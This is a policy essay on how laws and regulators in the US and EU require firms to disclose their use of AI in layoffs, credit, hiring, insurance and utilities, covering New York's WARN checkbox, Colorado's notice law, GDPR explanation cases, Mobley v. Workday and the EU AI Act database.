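New York State's experiment is much simpler. Under the state's Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act, large employers must usually give 90 days' notice of a plant closure or mass layoff. A mass layoff is one that affects at least 250 full-time workers, or at least 25 if they make up at least a third of the staff at a site.

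In January 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul told the state's labour department to collect more information through these notices. Since March 2025, employers have ticked a box on the form to indicate whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs. Those that tick yes must name the technology.

The National Law Review reported that a little more than a year after the change, over 160 companies had filed notices and none had blamed AI or automation. Giella (2026) still reported none in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*, published on December 3, but only for "the year since" the change, so her count may not include the latest notices.

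None of the 160 companies ticked the box, so the true rate of yes answers is probably well under 5%, though it needn't be zero. If each company had a 5% chance of ticking the box, the chance that all 160 would leave it blank would be 0.95 to the power of 160, or about 1 in 3,700. If each had a 1% chance, it would be about 1 in 5. This calculation can't show whether technology rarely causes layoffs or employers rarely admit that it does.

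Perhaps technology didn't cause these layoffs. The form captures only large, sudden cuts. If a company with 1,000 employees uses AI to avoid replacing 60 people who leave during the year, it lays nobody off and files no notice, so AI could reduce employment a lot without appearing on any form. But the question also covers other automation, such as warehouse robots and self-service tills. The blank boxes are accurate only if no new technology contributed to layoffs at any of the more than 160 companies, which is hard to believe.

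Companies also blame AI elsewhere. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which tracks job cuts across the US, found that employers cited AI for 54,694 cuts by the end of November 2025 and for 142,393 by the same point in 2026, or 21% of that year's total. These figures count jobs, so a few huge layoffs outside New York could make up much of the total. They also depend on what employers choose to announce, and an executive might blame AI, which sounds efficient, when the real problem is weak sales.

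Companies may be more willing to tell investors than state officials that AI replaced staff, because investors may reward them for it while officials, unions and journalists may ask awkward questions. A good test would be to compare companies' public statements blaming AI for layoffs in New York with the notices they filed for the same layoffs. If a company left the AI box blank, at least one of its two statements was misleading.

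The wording gives employers room to avoid answering yes. Suppose an insurer buys claims software in January, then merges two offices in September and lays off 80 people. The software made the merger possible, but the insurer could plausibly attribute the layoffs to the merger. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer quoted by Giella, argues that until there is clear guidance on what counts and whether the question is mandatory, "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox". But vague wording can't be the whole explanation, because if employers were merely confused, a few cautious ones would have ticked the box to be safe.

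Lawyers disagree about whether employers have to answer. Gutstein and Uddin (2025), in *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI-Related Layoffs*, describe the checkbox as mandatory, while Goldfarb thinks this is unclear. A penalty would be hard to apply in any case. To show that a blank box was false, the state would have to prove why a company cut jobs, and the evidence would be in the company's internal plans. Companies also gain nothing by ticking the box, which leads to a follow-up question and perhaps bad publicity.

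The most likely explanation is that technology contributed to layoffs at some employers, and they left the box blank whenever they were in doubt. This is another case of null compliance, this time under a rule with only one question. It doesn't show that any particular company lied.

### Copying the question elsewhere

Other states have copied the idea despite these results. California's SB 951, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 30, 2026, requires extra disclosures when AI or other automated technology causes a mass layoff, relocation or termination. It takes effect in July 2027, and the state will publish a summary every quarter. Putting the duty in a statute should settle whether it is mandatory, but according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*, the law leaves the existing penalties unchanged. The requirement may also be easier to avoid than New York's question,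 because an employer can more easily deny that AI caused a layoff than that it contributed to one. Connecticut, whose new AI law also requires notices to job applicants, has added a similar question about layoffs.

In June 2026, both houses of New York's legislature passed a more ambitious measure, the AI Labor Information Act, according to the Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026). It would require listed companies and businesses with more than 50 employees to report to the state every year on their use of AI and its effects on workers. The governor hadn't signed it by August 27, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026).

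The annual report would fill some of the gaps in the layoff form. Employers would have to count the workers displaced by AI, the hours cut, the jobs created and the vacancies left unfilled. The company that avoids replacing 60 people would have to report those vacancies. Employers would also describe why they use AI, how people oversee it and whether it handles sensitive personal data.

Every covered employer would have to report each year, so officials could see which ones had failed to file. They still couldn't easily tell whether a report of zero job losses from AI was true, since the employer would decide which losses to attribute to AI. The public would see only totals by industry, region and business size, so a worker couldn't look up a particular employer.

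A bill in Congress, the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, would have companies and federal agencies nationwide report AI-related layoffs to the US Department of Labor, which would compile the answers in a public report. Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it in 2025, and a bipartisan group introduced a House version in June 2026. National figures would make it easier to compare industries and to spot companies that tell investors one thing and the government another. But if employers answer as they have in New York, the department will have very few AI-related layoffs to report.

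## What can a person judged by an AI system find out?

New York's rules make employers announce their use of AI to the public or the state. Other laws give information to the person a firm has judged. That person may receive a notice without asking, may have a right to demand an explanation, or may sue and obtain documents through the court.

Suppose Ana, who is 52, applies for a car loan and an office job in the same week. Each firm uses an AI model to score her, and both turn her down. What she can find out about each decision depends on where she lives and whether it was about the loan or the job.

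### The lender's letter

In the US, laws from the 1970s give Ana stronger rights as a borrower than as a job applicant. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the rules that implement it, Regulation B, a lender generally has 30 days after receiving her completed application to notify her of its decision. If the lender refuses, it must give its main reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. The reasons must be specific, so the lender can't just say that she failed to meet internal standards or fell short of a qualifying score. If the lender relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to name the agency that supplied the report and explain how she can get a free copy and dispute errors.

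Neither law requires the lender to tell Ana that a model scored her. The official commentary on Regulation B says the lender also needn't explain how or why a factor counted against her. If the letter gives "length of employment" as a reason, she can't tell whether she needed one more month in her job or five more years.

The reasons also depend on how the lender works them out. For a points-based score, the commentary accepts at least two methods. A lender can compare Ana's points on each factor with the average for applicants who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. The factors on which she falls furthest below the average become the reasons in her letter. Suppose her points are as follows:

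| Factor | Ana | Average, just passed | Average, all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of employment | 10 | 25 | 18 |
| Income | 30 | 36 | 42 |

Compared with applicants who just passed, Ana is 15 points behind on employment and 6 on income, so her main problem is her short time in the job. Compared with all applicants, she is 8 points behind on employment and 12 on income, so her main problem is her income. The lender could lawfully give either reason in its letter, but Ana would try to fix a different problem depending on which one she was given. With more complicated models, which have hundreds of inputs that affect one another, the lender has even more choice over which reason to give.

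### What employers must tell applicants

No general federal law makes the employer give Ana a reason. Some states have begun to fill this gap.

Since January 1, 2026, employers in Illinois have had to give notice when they use AI in decisions such as hiring, promotion and discipline. The duty covers applicants as well as employees, according to Bloomberg Government's *Illinois Proposes Notice Rules for AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). Failing to give notice is a civil rights violation. The Washington Legal Foundation explains that the statute lets the state's Department of Human Rights decide the notice's timing, content and delivery. The department published draft rules in May 2026. They would have required employers to identify the product, the decisions it affects, its purpose, the data it collects and the jobs involved, according to Ogletree Deakins, an employment law firm.

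The department withdrew the draft within weeks, before its public hearing. Seyfarth's *Illinois Department of Human Rights Temporarily Withdraws Proposed Rules* (2026) points out that employers must still give notice but don't know what a compliant notice looks like. A cautious employer might send Ana a page of detail, while another might add a line to every job advert saying that it "may use AI in recruitment", from which she would learn almost nothing.

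California's rules, which take effect on January 1, 2027, require much more. By the time a business collects the data, it must explain which kinds of personal information affect the tool's output, how it uses the output and what part people play. It must also describe any right to opt out and how to request more information. Ana could later ask for the output itself and an explanation of how the business used it.

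But perhaps few employers will have to do any of this, because the rules cover only tools that "substantially replace" human decision-making. As Zweifel-Keegan explains in *A view from DC* (2026), they don't cover a tool if a person knows how to interpret its output, reviews that output along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. The rules also exempt most small businesses. Even a covered employer doesn't have to offer an opt-out if it uses the tool only to assess applicants' ability to do the job and the tool works without unlawful discrimination.

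### Colorado's law, before and after its rewriting

Colorado's first AI law, passed in 2024, would have required developers and deployers to take steps to prevent discrimination by high-risk systems, but it never took effect. Lawmakers postponed it from February to June 30, 2026, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. On April 27, a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement, as Scace reports in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026). On May 14, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that focuses on notices and individual rights. The replacement takes effect on January 1, 2027, although the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) warned in May that a legal challenge by the AI company xAI could delay it.

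The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), covers employment, credit, housing, insurance, health care, education and essential public services. It applies when a tool's output "materially influences" a decision, meaning that the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. The deployer must give notice before using the tool, but a prominent public posting is enough. If the decision goes against Ana, it must send her three things within 30 days:

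- a plain description of the decision and the tool's role in it
- a simple way to request the tool's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data used
- an explanation of her rights

Ana can then correct factual errors in her data and ask a person to reconsider the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable". She can't demand a correction to the score itself. The deployer can withhold trade secrets if it tells her it has done so. The law doesn't cover fraud prevention, so a bank whose model wrongly flags her as a fraudster may owe her no explanation.

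How much Ana learns will depend on the Attorney General's final rules, which are due by January 1. The first draft, published in August as the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), would require the deployer to disclose a score if it was a main reason for the refusal. In one example, a landlord charges a tenant a double deposit and has to reveal that the tenant scored 82 out of 100 for the risk of property damage, based on rental history and credit score. In another, an employer tells a rejected candidate that it gave an automated score the same weight as its interviewers' scores. That employer would owe the candidate nothing under New York City's hiring law, because the score doesn't outweigh the interviews. In California, whether the employer owed the candidate anything would depend on how carefully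 the interviewers reviewed the score.

A revised draft from October would presume that a tool influenced a decision if the decision-maker reviewed the tool's output about the person and the outcome matched it. The firm could rebut this presumption with evidence, for example that a reviewer independently examined substantial information. Crenshaw (2026) objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, that the presumption confuses correlation with causation, since a trained reviewer may independently reach the same answer as the tool (*Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*).

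That is a fair point about any single decision, but the presumption only requires the firm to explain itself, and the firm has the records of what its reviewer looked at. If Ana had to prove that the tool influenced the decision before getting an explanation, she would need the explanation to prove it.

The Chamber also opposes giving people their scores, arguing that they could use the scores to work out how a model operates and then cheat it. This argument is plausible for fraud models, which the law already excludes. It is weaker for ordinary job applicants, who would each learn one number after the decision, although a group that pooled their scores and application details could learn more.

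The notices compare as follows:

| Law | When Ana is notified | What the notice must contain |
|---|---|---|
| Federal credit laws | Usually within 30 days of a completed application | Main reasons, or her right to ask for them |
| Illinois (employment only) | Not specified | That the employer uses AI, with no further detail specified |
| California, from January 2027 | When the business collects her data, or earlier | How the tool works and is used, and her rights |
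| Colorado, from January 2027 | Before use, and within 30 days of a bad outcome | At first, only that a tool is used and how to learn more; later, its role in the decision and her rights |

From October 2027, Connecticut will require notices that include the tool's trade name and the sources of its data. The Washington Legal Foundation notes that lawmakers dropped an earlier requirement to give the core reasons for an adverse decision.

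### Do people use the notices?

Direct evidence on whether applicants read AI notices is scarce, partly because most of the laws requiring them are new. The best evidence comes from New York City, where investigators found few notices and the city received few complaints. Many applicants may never have seen a notice, so the small number of complaints is weak evidence of how people would respond to a good one.

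Notices given before a decision are probably the least useful. When Ana applies for the job, she wants it, and she may have no alternative to the employer's system. A notice after a refusal reaches her when she has a reason to read it. She may understand that her "length of employment" counted against her, but she can't judge from that whether the model treated her fairly.

She may also find there isn't much she can do. In Colorado, the employer must make a person available to reconsider the decision only if that is commercially reasonable, and it may have filled the post by then. The law gives her no new right to sue. According to the legislature's summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the Attorney General enforces the law, and until 2030 must first give a firm 60 days to fix any violation that can be fixed. The Attorney General's office has also indicated that it will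 focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while firms adapt.

A notice law can change what firms do even if applicants never read the letters. Under Colorado's August draft, a deployer that couldn't explain a tool's main reasons for an adverse result would break the rules. The employment law firm Fisher Phillips therefore warns employers that they won't be able to use a tool for Colorado employment decisions if its vendor can't supply those reasons. Vendors would then have to build tools that produce explanations, but only if the final rules keep the requirement and someone enforces it.

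### Asking for an explanation in Europe

If Ana lived in the EU, she could use the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) to obtain the personal data a firm holds about her. If the firm made a significant decision about her solely by automated means, she could also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". Some credit scores count as such decisions, because a 2023 ruling on the German agency SCHUFA treated a score as a decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

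In the leading case on what that information must contain, an Austrian mobile operator refused a €10-a-month phone contract to a woman whom the courts call CK, because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had judged her not creditworthy in an automated assessment. The data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment. The agency challenged the order in court, arguing that trade secrets protected it from having to tell her anything more.

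According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), an Austrian court found in October 2019 that the agency had broken the GDPR, but CK still didn't get her explanation. The City of Vienna, which was supposed to enforce the decision, ruled that the agency had done enough, although the agency had given her no new information. It had told her only that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". Her score also suggested very good credit, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal.

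CK appealed, and the court in Vienna asked an expert what the agency would have to hand over. The expert listed the data about CK, the formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. The expert said the agency would also have to provide a list of scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check this information.

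The EU Court took a different approach in February 2025, confirming that people have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles the firm "actually applied" to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed list of every step is an adequate explanation, because most people couldn't follow it. The court suggested that telling someone how far a change in their data would have led to a different result could be enough. For example, a lender could tell Ana that it would have accepted her if her income had been €200 a month higher.

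This is probably more useful to Ana than the formula, because it gives her something to aim for or dispute. But she would have to take the lender's word for it. Even if the answer about her income were accurate, she wouldn't learn whether the lender would have accepted a 35-year-old on her current salary, unless she knew to ask.

The court also ruled that a country can't decide in advance to deny people access whenever it would reveal a trade secret, as Austrian law generally had. A firm that claims a trade secret must hand the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. The same applies to data about other people, such as the scores that the expert wanted CK to have.

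Firms can therefore no longer refuse to explain a decision simply by claiming a trade secret. But someone like CK may still have to rely on an official to check the firm's account, and she needs persistence to get that far. The EU Court ruled more than five years after she first won in Austria, and the case then went back to Vienna.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to explanation that covers more decisions than the GDPR's. It applies to most of the uses that the act lists as high-risk, including hiring and credit scoring. A person can ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR right, it doesn't require the decision to be solely automated, so an employer couldn't avoid it by having a recruiter approve the result. The person must believe that the decision harmed their health, safety or fundamental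 rights, and the article applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. Under the act's original timetable, the article was due to apply from August 2026.

### What the Uber and Ola drivers obtained

Drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola have made more organised use of the GDPR. With support from a union, they sued in Amsterdam for access to their data and over Uber's decisions to remove some drivers for alleged fraud. A lower court rejected most of the claims against Uber in 2021. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal largely sided with the drivers.

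The appeal court found that human involvement in some of the removals had been little more than symbolic, so those removals counted as automated decisions and Uber had to explain them. Uber also had to explain how its systems set fares and matched drivers with passengers, and Ola had to explain the fraud scores and earnings profiles it assigned to drivers. The companies' trade secrets didn't justify a complete refusal to provide this information.

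Enforcement was again a problem. In October 2023, a Dutch court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties because it still hadn't properly explained the removals to two of the drivers. The drivers mainly obtained court orders for explanations, and got no general account of how the systems treated the whole workforce.

### Why letters from refused applicants don't reveal a pattern

The drivers had an advantage over Ana because they did the same work for the same companies and had a union to bring them together. Even if refused borrowers found one another and compared their letters, they would lack the most important figures.

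Someone who collected every refusal letter from two lenders might not be able to tell which one treated older people worse, because the letters don't show how many people applied. Suppose that 1,000 people over 50 and 1,000 younger people apply to one lender, and its model refuses 30% of the older group and 20% of the younger. Another lender gets applications from 1,500 older people and 1,000 younger people, and refuses 20% of each group. Both lenders send 300 refusal letters to older applicants and 200 to younger ones.

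To tell them apart, Ana would need to know how many people each lender accepted, and their ages. Accepted applicants get no refusal letter and have little reason to ask for an explanation. The GDPR entitles her only to her own data, and the American notices cover only her own case. Each lender may be able to calculate the rates from its records, but outsiders usually need a regulator or a lawsuit to get them.

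### Mobley v. Workday

American lawsuits are powerful because of discovery, the stage before trial when each side can demand documents, written answers and sworn testimony from the other. If a company refuses, the judge can order it to comply. But before discovery starts, a plaintiff normally has to persuade the judge that the claim is plausible, without the documents that might prove it. Much of what the parties exchange also stays confidential, so the public mostly learns what lawyers quote in their filings.

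Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday, whose software many employers use to handle applications, and every employer rejected him, according to a law firm's note on Mondaq. In 2023, he sued Workday rather than the employers, alleging discrimination based on race, age and disability. This was risky because Workday maintains that its customers make the decisions. But the judge let the case continue on the theory that the software takes part in decisions by recommending some candidates and rejecting others. Suing the vendor also meant that one case could reach hundreds of employers.

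On May 16, 2025, Judge Rita Lin gave preliminary approval to a collective action for applicants aged 40 and over, so other applicants could be notified and choose to join. Workday had objected that the group could include hundreds of millions of people. Lin answered that "allegedly widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice", as quoted in *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit* (Mealey's).

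To notify the right people, the court needed to know which employers had used the tools. In July 2025, Lin ordered Workday to list the customers that had enabled its HiredScore AI features, even though Workday had bought that technology after Mobley first sued, according to HR Dive. Livermore Vine (2025) reported that Workday could leave out customers if it could "determine definitively" that they had received no scores or rankings from those features. HR Dive later reported that the list was to go to an administrator by September 10, a step that would not itself make it public. Still, none of the notice laws would have produced a list of employers that had enabled a particular vendor's AI.

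More than 15,000 people have joined the collective. This suggests that many people will respond to a notice that offers them something to do, although the total doesn't show what share of those who saw the notice responded.

On November 10, 2026, Workday asked Judge Lin to break up the collective and reject the plaintiffs' request for broader class actions, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday argues that "there is no evidence" that its AI features scored the overwhelming majority of people who joined. It adds that the plaintiffs described the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that hadn't.

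If those figures are right, only about 18% of these employers had switched on any of the features, so an applicant who blamed Workday's AI for a rejection would usually have been wrong. But applicants can learn little from how an employer treats them, since employers that had switched the features on looked identical from outside to those that hadn't. Workday is faulting applicants for lacking evidence that only it and its customers could have collected.

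Discovery may not settle the matter either. Workday says the data it handed over contains no ages, so the plaintiffs' expert didn't analyse whether the software treated older applicants differently. It says the expert also declined to give an opinion on causation. The court hasn't ruled on these arguments. Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027, about four years after Mobley sued.

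## Do registers and reports to sector regulators give a fuller picture?

The judge in the Workday case obtained a list of employers that had switched on one vendor's AI, but only after a lawsuit. A register could produce such lists routinely. It is a database, run by a public body, in which organisations must enter their AI systems, usually before using them. Sector regulators for banks, insurers and utilities can also ask the firms they supervise about AI and demand records if an answer looks wrong.

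The EU's planned register is the most ambitious so far, but it will leave out most private firms that use AI. Sector regulators can learn much more about the firms they supervise, though they publish little of it.

### What the EU's database will contain

The EU's AI Act calls for a mostly public database of high-risk AI systems. It generally covers systems whose purpose is listed in the act's Annex III, which includes hiring, managing workers, credit scoring, pricing life and health insurance, and policing.

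The act calls a developer a "provider". Under the rules on the European Commission's *Article 49* page, a provider must register itself and its system before selling the system or putting it into service. The European Commission's *Annex VIII* page sets out what the provider must enter, including:

- its name and contact details
- the system's trade name and intended purpose
- a short description of the data the system uses and how it works
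- the countries where the system is available
- the instructions for use

None of the fields lists the firms that use the system. A deployer has to register only if it is a public body or acts on behalf of one. For other deployers, "there is no obligation to register", according to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* for the database. The act's preamble (reproduced on Mishcon de Reya's *Article 71* page) says they should be able to register voluntarily. Few are likely to, since an entry would mostly help journalists, regulators and claimants' lawyers.

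Suppose a vendor sells CV-ranking software to 300 employers, one of which is a city council. The database would contain one entry from the vendor and one from the council, but nothing about the other 299.

A bank that builds a scoring model for its own use has to register because it is a provider as well as a deployer, but a bank that buys a similar model does not. The database will therefore reveal least about the business areas where firms buy the largest share of their AI instead of building it, which in British finance is human resources.

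Systems for law enforcement, migration and border control go into a section of the database that only the Commission and certain national authorities can read, and countries register critical infrastructure systems themselves. AI research isn't on the list, so the database won't show that an AI company is using an unreleased model to build the next one. The act has separate duties for general-purpose models.

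### Systems that providers consider harmless

A provider can also conclude that its system isn't high-risk even though its purpose is on the list. Article 6(3) of the act allows this if, for example, the system performs only a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a person to assess. A tool that sorts CVs by language might qualify, but not one that profiles the applicants.

Providers decide for themselves whether their products are exempt, and an exemption saves them a lot of work. The act therefore requires them to register exempt systems too. In November 2025, the Commission proposed dropping this requirement. Industry largely welcomed the proposal, while civil society groups and some legislators objected that it could create a loophole, according to IAPP's *A view from Brussels*. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, put the requirement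 back, as the briefing *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains.

The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), did shorten the register entry by deleting two fields. According to the earlier wording in Statewatch's *Annex II*, one was a short summary of why the provider considered the system not to be high-risk, and the other was a list of the countries where it was available. The provider still has to state which condition it relies on, so a reader will be able to see that a vendor says its CV tool performs a narrow procedural task, but not the vendor's reasons.

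Regulators should be able to request the full assessment, which the provider has to write before launch. The shorter entries are still useful because they give regulators a list of borderline cases to check. Without them, exempt systems would not appear in the register, including any that providers had wrongly exempted.

### A duty to register, but nowhere to do it

The amendments also delayed the main rules on high-risk systems, which were due to apply from August 2, 2026. The rules now apply from December 2, 2027 to systems used for the purposes on the list, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices.

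But the amendments did not move Article 49, which contains the duty to register. Henning (2026) reported in *Civil society warns EU AI Act delays weaken critical safeguards* that firms might therefore have had to register by August 2, 2026, although the Commission doesn't expect to have the database ready until the second half of 2027. A firm could argue that no system counts as high-risk yet, because the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are among those postponed. Either way, a regulator seems unlikely to punish a firm for not registering before the database exists.

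The European Commission has a test version online. Its *Deployments* page lists 22 uses of AI, but they appear to be dummy entries. One organisation is called "Demo Deployer", and a product called VisionAI 3000 is listed as doing educational work for a border control agency.

The treatment of older systems could matter more than the delay. The act exempts high-risk systems that are on the market before the rules start to apply, unless their design later changes significantly. The exemption also covers new copies of the same model. A vendor that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 could apparently keep selling it to new employers for years without registering it. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case.

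Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, warned that this rewards companies for launching their riskiest systems early, since those carry the most obligations, according to Tech Policy Press' *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*. How long the exemption lasts will depend on what counts as a significant change. Vendors often retrain and update AI products, so a strict regulator could bring many of these products under the act fairly quickly.

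### What European employers must tell workers

The database does not cover private employers, but under the rules on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, they will have to inform workers' representatives and affected workers before using a high-risk system in the workplace. Under the same article, they must give similar notice to other people whom a listed system helps to judge, including job applicants. Both duties now start in December 2027.

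The law firm Freshfields thinks it isn't entirely clear whether the duty to workers applies independently of other rules. The article refers to existing EU and national rules on informing workers, so some employers may argue that they owe only what those rules already require. If they are right, workers in countries with weak consultation rights would gain little.

The notice goes to the workforce, not the public, but a union could use it alongside the database. If an employer names the product, the union can look up its intended purpose and instructions, then check whether the employer is following them. A union with members at hundreds of firms could also compile the list of users that the database lacks. Job applicants would find this much harder because they have no union at the firm that rejected them.

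### What governments' own registers have missed

Registers of private AI use are nearly untested, but several governments have been listing their own systems for years. This should be easier than registering private use, because a government can order its departments to report and the departments have no competitors to worry about.

Since 2024, UK central government departments have had to publish records of algorithmic tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that interact with the public directly. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee reported in March 2025 that only 33 records had been published by that January.

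American federal agencies list their AI uses every year under a 2020 executive order. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, reported in December 2023 that 20 agencies had listed about 1,200 current and planned uses. Fifteen of the 20 lists contained incomplete or inaccurate information. A year later, the total had passed 1,700, and agencies considered 227 of those uses likely to affect people's rights or safety. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies don't have to publish such lists.

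The American total was more than 50 times the British one, but this is weak evidence of which government used more AI. The US government is larger, and its inventories include uses that don't involve the public, such as predicting when equipment will fail. Even the 227 American cases may not be comparable with the 33 British ones, because the two governments define important cases differently.

New York City publishes a yearly list of its agencies' algorithmic tools under Local Law 35. The March 2026 list documented a record number of tools, according to a city spokesperson quoted in City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). Agencies may have been using more tools, or they may have become better at reporting them.

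The State Comptroller isn't satisfied with the list. A 2023 audit of a sample of agencies, including the police and the children's services department, found "incomplete and ad hoc approaches" to governing AI. A follow-up found that by April 2026 the city had only partly carried out the audit's recommendations. It had defined AI, set up a steering committee and begun to assess the risks of its tools. But it still had no complete inventory, relied on agencies to report their own tools, and left some of the risk assessments voluntary.

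The city also lacked a formal way for the public to raise concerns about these systems. Its council has ordered a new Office of Algorithmic Accountability to review tools and create a complaints process. The office was due to be set up by June 2026. By the end of the summer, City Hall had budgeted for six posts but announced little else, City & State reported.

If city agencies don't fully report their tools to their own government, private firms with more to lose probably won't do better when they are simply trusted to report. The EU can fine companies, which gives them a stronger reason to register, but only if somebody notices the missing entry. In New York and Washington, auditors who could question agencies and inspect their records found the gaps. Most private firms have no such auditor for their use of AI.

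### What bank examiners can see

Banks are an exception because government examiners inspect them regularly. American examiners can demand a bank's internal records, and teams of them are permanently assigned to the largest banks.

For fifteen years, these examiners could expect to find a list of models. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on the risks of relying on models, known at the Federal Reserve as SR 11-7. The agencies told banks to keep an inventory of the models they were using, were developing or had recently retired. For a credit-scoring model, the inventory would record its purpose, inputs and outputs, any restrictions on its use and when someone had last validated it. The validators were supposed to be independent of the people who had built the model.

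An examiner could pick a model from the inventory, read its validation report and ask for the underlying loan data, which include the acceptance figures missing from refusal letters.

On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7. They also withdrew several related documents, including the OCC's 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models (Orrick, *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks*, 2026). The agencies wanted an approach that depends more on each bank's size and risks.

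The new guidance still discusses testing, validation, controls and products from outside vendors, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). But the agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets, and they say a bank will face no supervisory criticism for not following it. The old guidance wasn't law either, but banks relied on it heavily, as Orrick notes.

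The new guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents, on the grounds that they are "novel and rapidly evolving". It still covers a conventional credit-scoring model, but not a language model that reads loan applications and recommends which to refuse. There is a reasonable case for not applying old validation methods to a technology they don't fit. The agencies plan to ask for comments on how banks use AI, but for now the guidance leaves out the systems that are changing fastest.

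Examiners can still demand records, because that power comes from statute. A bank that keeps an inventory will still have to hand it over on request. But some banks may keep poorer inventories, and an examiner would then have to piece together what AI those banks use.

### A questionnaire for insurers

American insurers answer to state regulators, who coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). In 2025, one of its working groups proposed a standard set of questions about AI, the AI Systems Evaluation Tool. It has four parts, according to Foley & Lardner's *What To Do If You Receive an NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool*:

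| Part | What it asks about |
|---|---|
| Exhibit A | How much AI the insurer uses |
| Exhibit B | How the insurer manages the risks |
| Exhibit C | Details of high-risk systems |
| Exhibit D | The data behind its models |

A regulator can start with the first part and use the others to look more closely at whatever seems important. For example, if a health insurer reports that it uses models to handle claims, the regulator could ask what data the models use and how the insurer tests them.

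Twelve states, including California, Florida and Pennsylvania, began piloting the NAIC's AI Evaluation Tool in March 2026. By the summer, all of them had sent questions to insurers or were about to, according to minutes from the NAIC (2026). Some used the tool to examine how insurers treat customers, others in financial reviews or more general inquiries. The pilot was due to end in September. Monitaur, which sells AI governance software to insurers, wrote in *The NAIC AI Evaluation Tool Pilot Closes Next Month* (2026) that the working group would then spend two months refining the questions. The group has also renamed the tool the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement.

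The pilot won't show how much AI American insurers use in general. The states chose to take part, as the NAIC (2026) recorded, and may be the ones most interested in the subject. Regulators don't have to use the tool, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC regulators to pilot an AI evaluation tool for insurer conduct exams* (2025), and they can change the questions to suit the company. This helps an examiner follow up an odd answer, but it makes the results harder to combine across states.

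Participating states planned to rely on their examination powers to keep the answers confidential. Confidentiality may make insurers more candid, but policyholders won't be able to look up whether their insurer used a model in deciding to refuse their claims.

### New York's electricity and gas companies

New York State has a simpler requirement for utilities. On September 17, 2026, its Public Service Commission voted to make them report on their AI twice a year, with the first reports due in 60 days. Each utility must explain how it uses AI and state whether its models are generative or an older kind, according to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026).

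Utilities use AI for inspections, power cuts and customer service. The commission's concerns include privacy and some models' tendency to make things up. One large utility, National Grid, said it would provide the inventory and pointed to its existing policies on customer data.

Most of these uses are less serious for an individual than a refused loan, but the rule is instructive because it lets officials see whose report is missing, which they can't do under New York City's hiring law. The state already knows which companies are utilities, and the duty to report doesn't depend on a company deciding that its software meets a narrow definition.

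A utility could still leave a system out of its report. But the commission will receive another report six months later, and a system first reported after years of use would raise questions.

### Public lists and private inspections

Registers and examinations fail in different ways. The main arrangements compare as follows:

| Arrangement | Who reports | Who can check | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
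| EU database | Providers and public bodies | National authorities | Most entries, but few names of private users |
| New York City's list | City agencies | State Comptroller | A yearly list with gaps |
| Bank examinations | Banks | Federal examiners | Almost nothing |
| Insurance tool | Insurers that regulators choose | State regulators | Little about any one insurer |
| New York utilities | Utilities in the state | Public Service Commission | Whatever the commission doesn't keep confidential |

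Examiners' biggest advantage is that they don't have to rely on a firm's own list. Suppose an insurer reports that it uses no AI to refuse claims, but a model contributed to 5% of its refusals. An examiner pulls the files on 100 refused claims at random. The chance that none of them involved the model is 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6%, so the sample will almost certainly include at least one that did. If the model contributed to only 1% of refusals, the chance that the sample includes none rises to about 37%.

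This check works only if the files record what the model did and the examiner recognises it. A claims handler who pastes medical notes into a chatbot without approval may leave no such record. Still, someone who reads a public register can't make the check at all.

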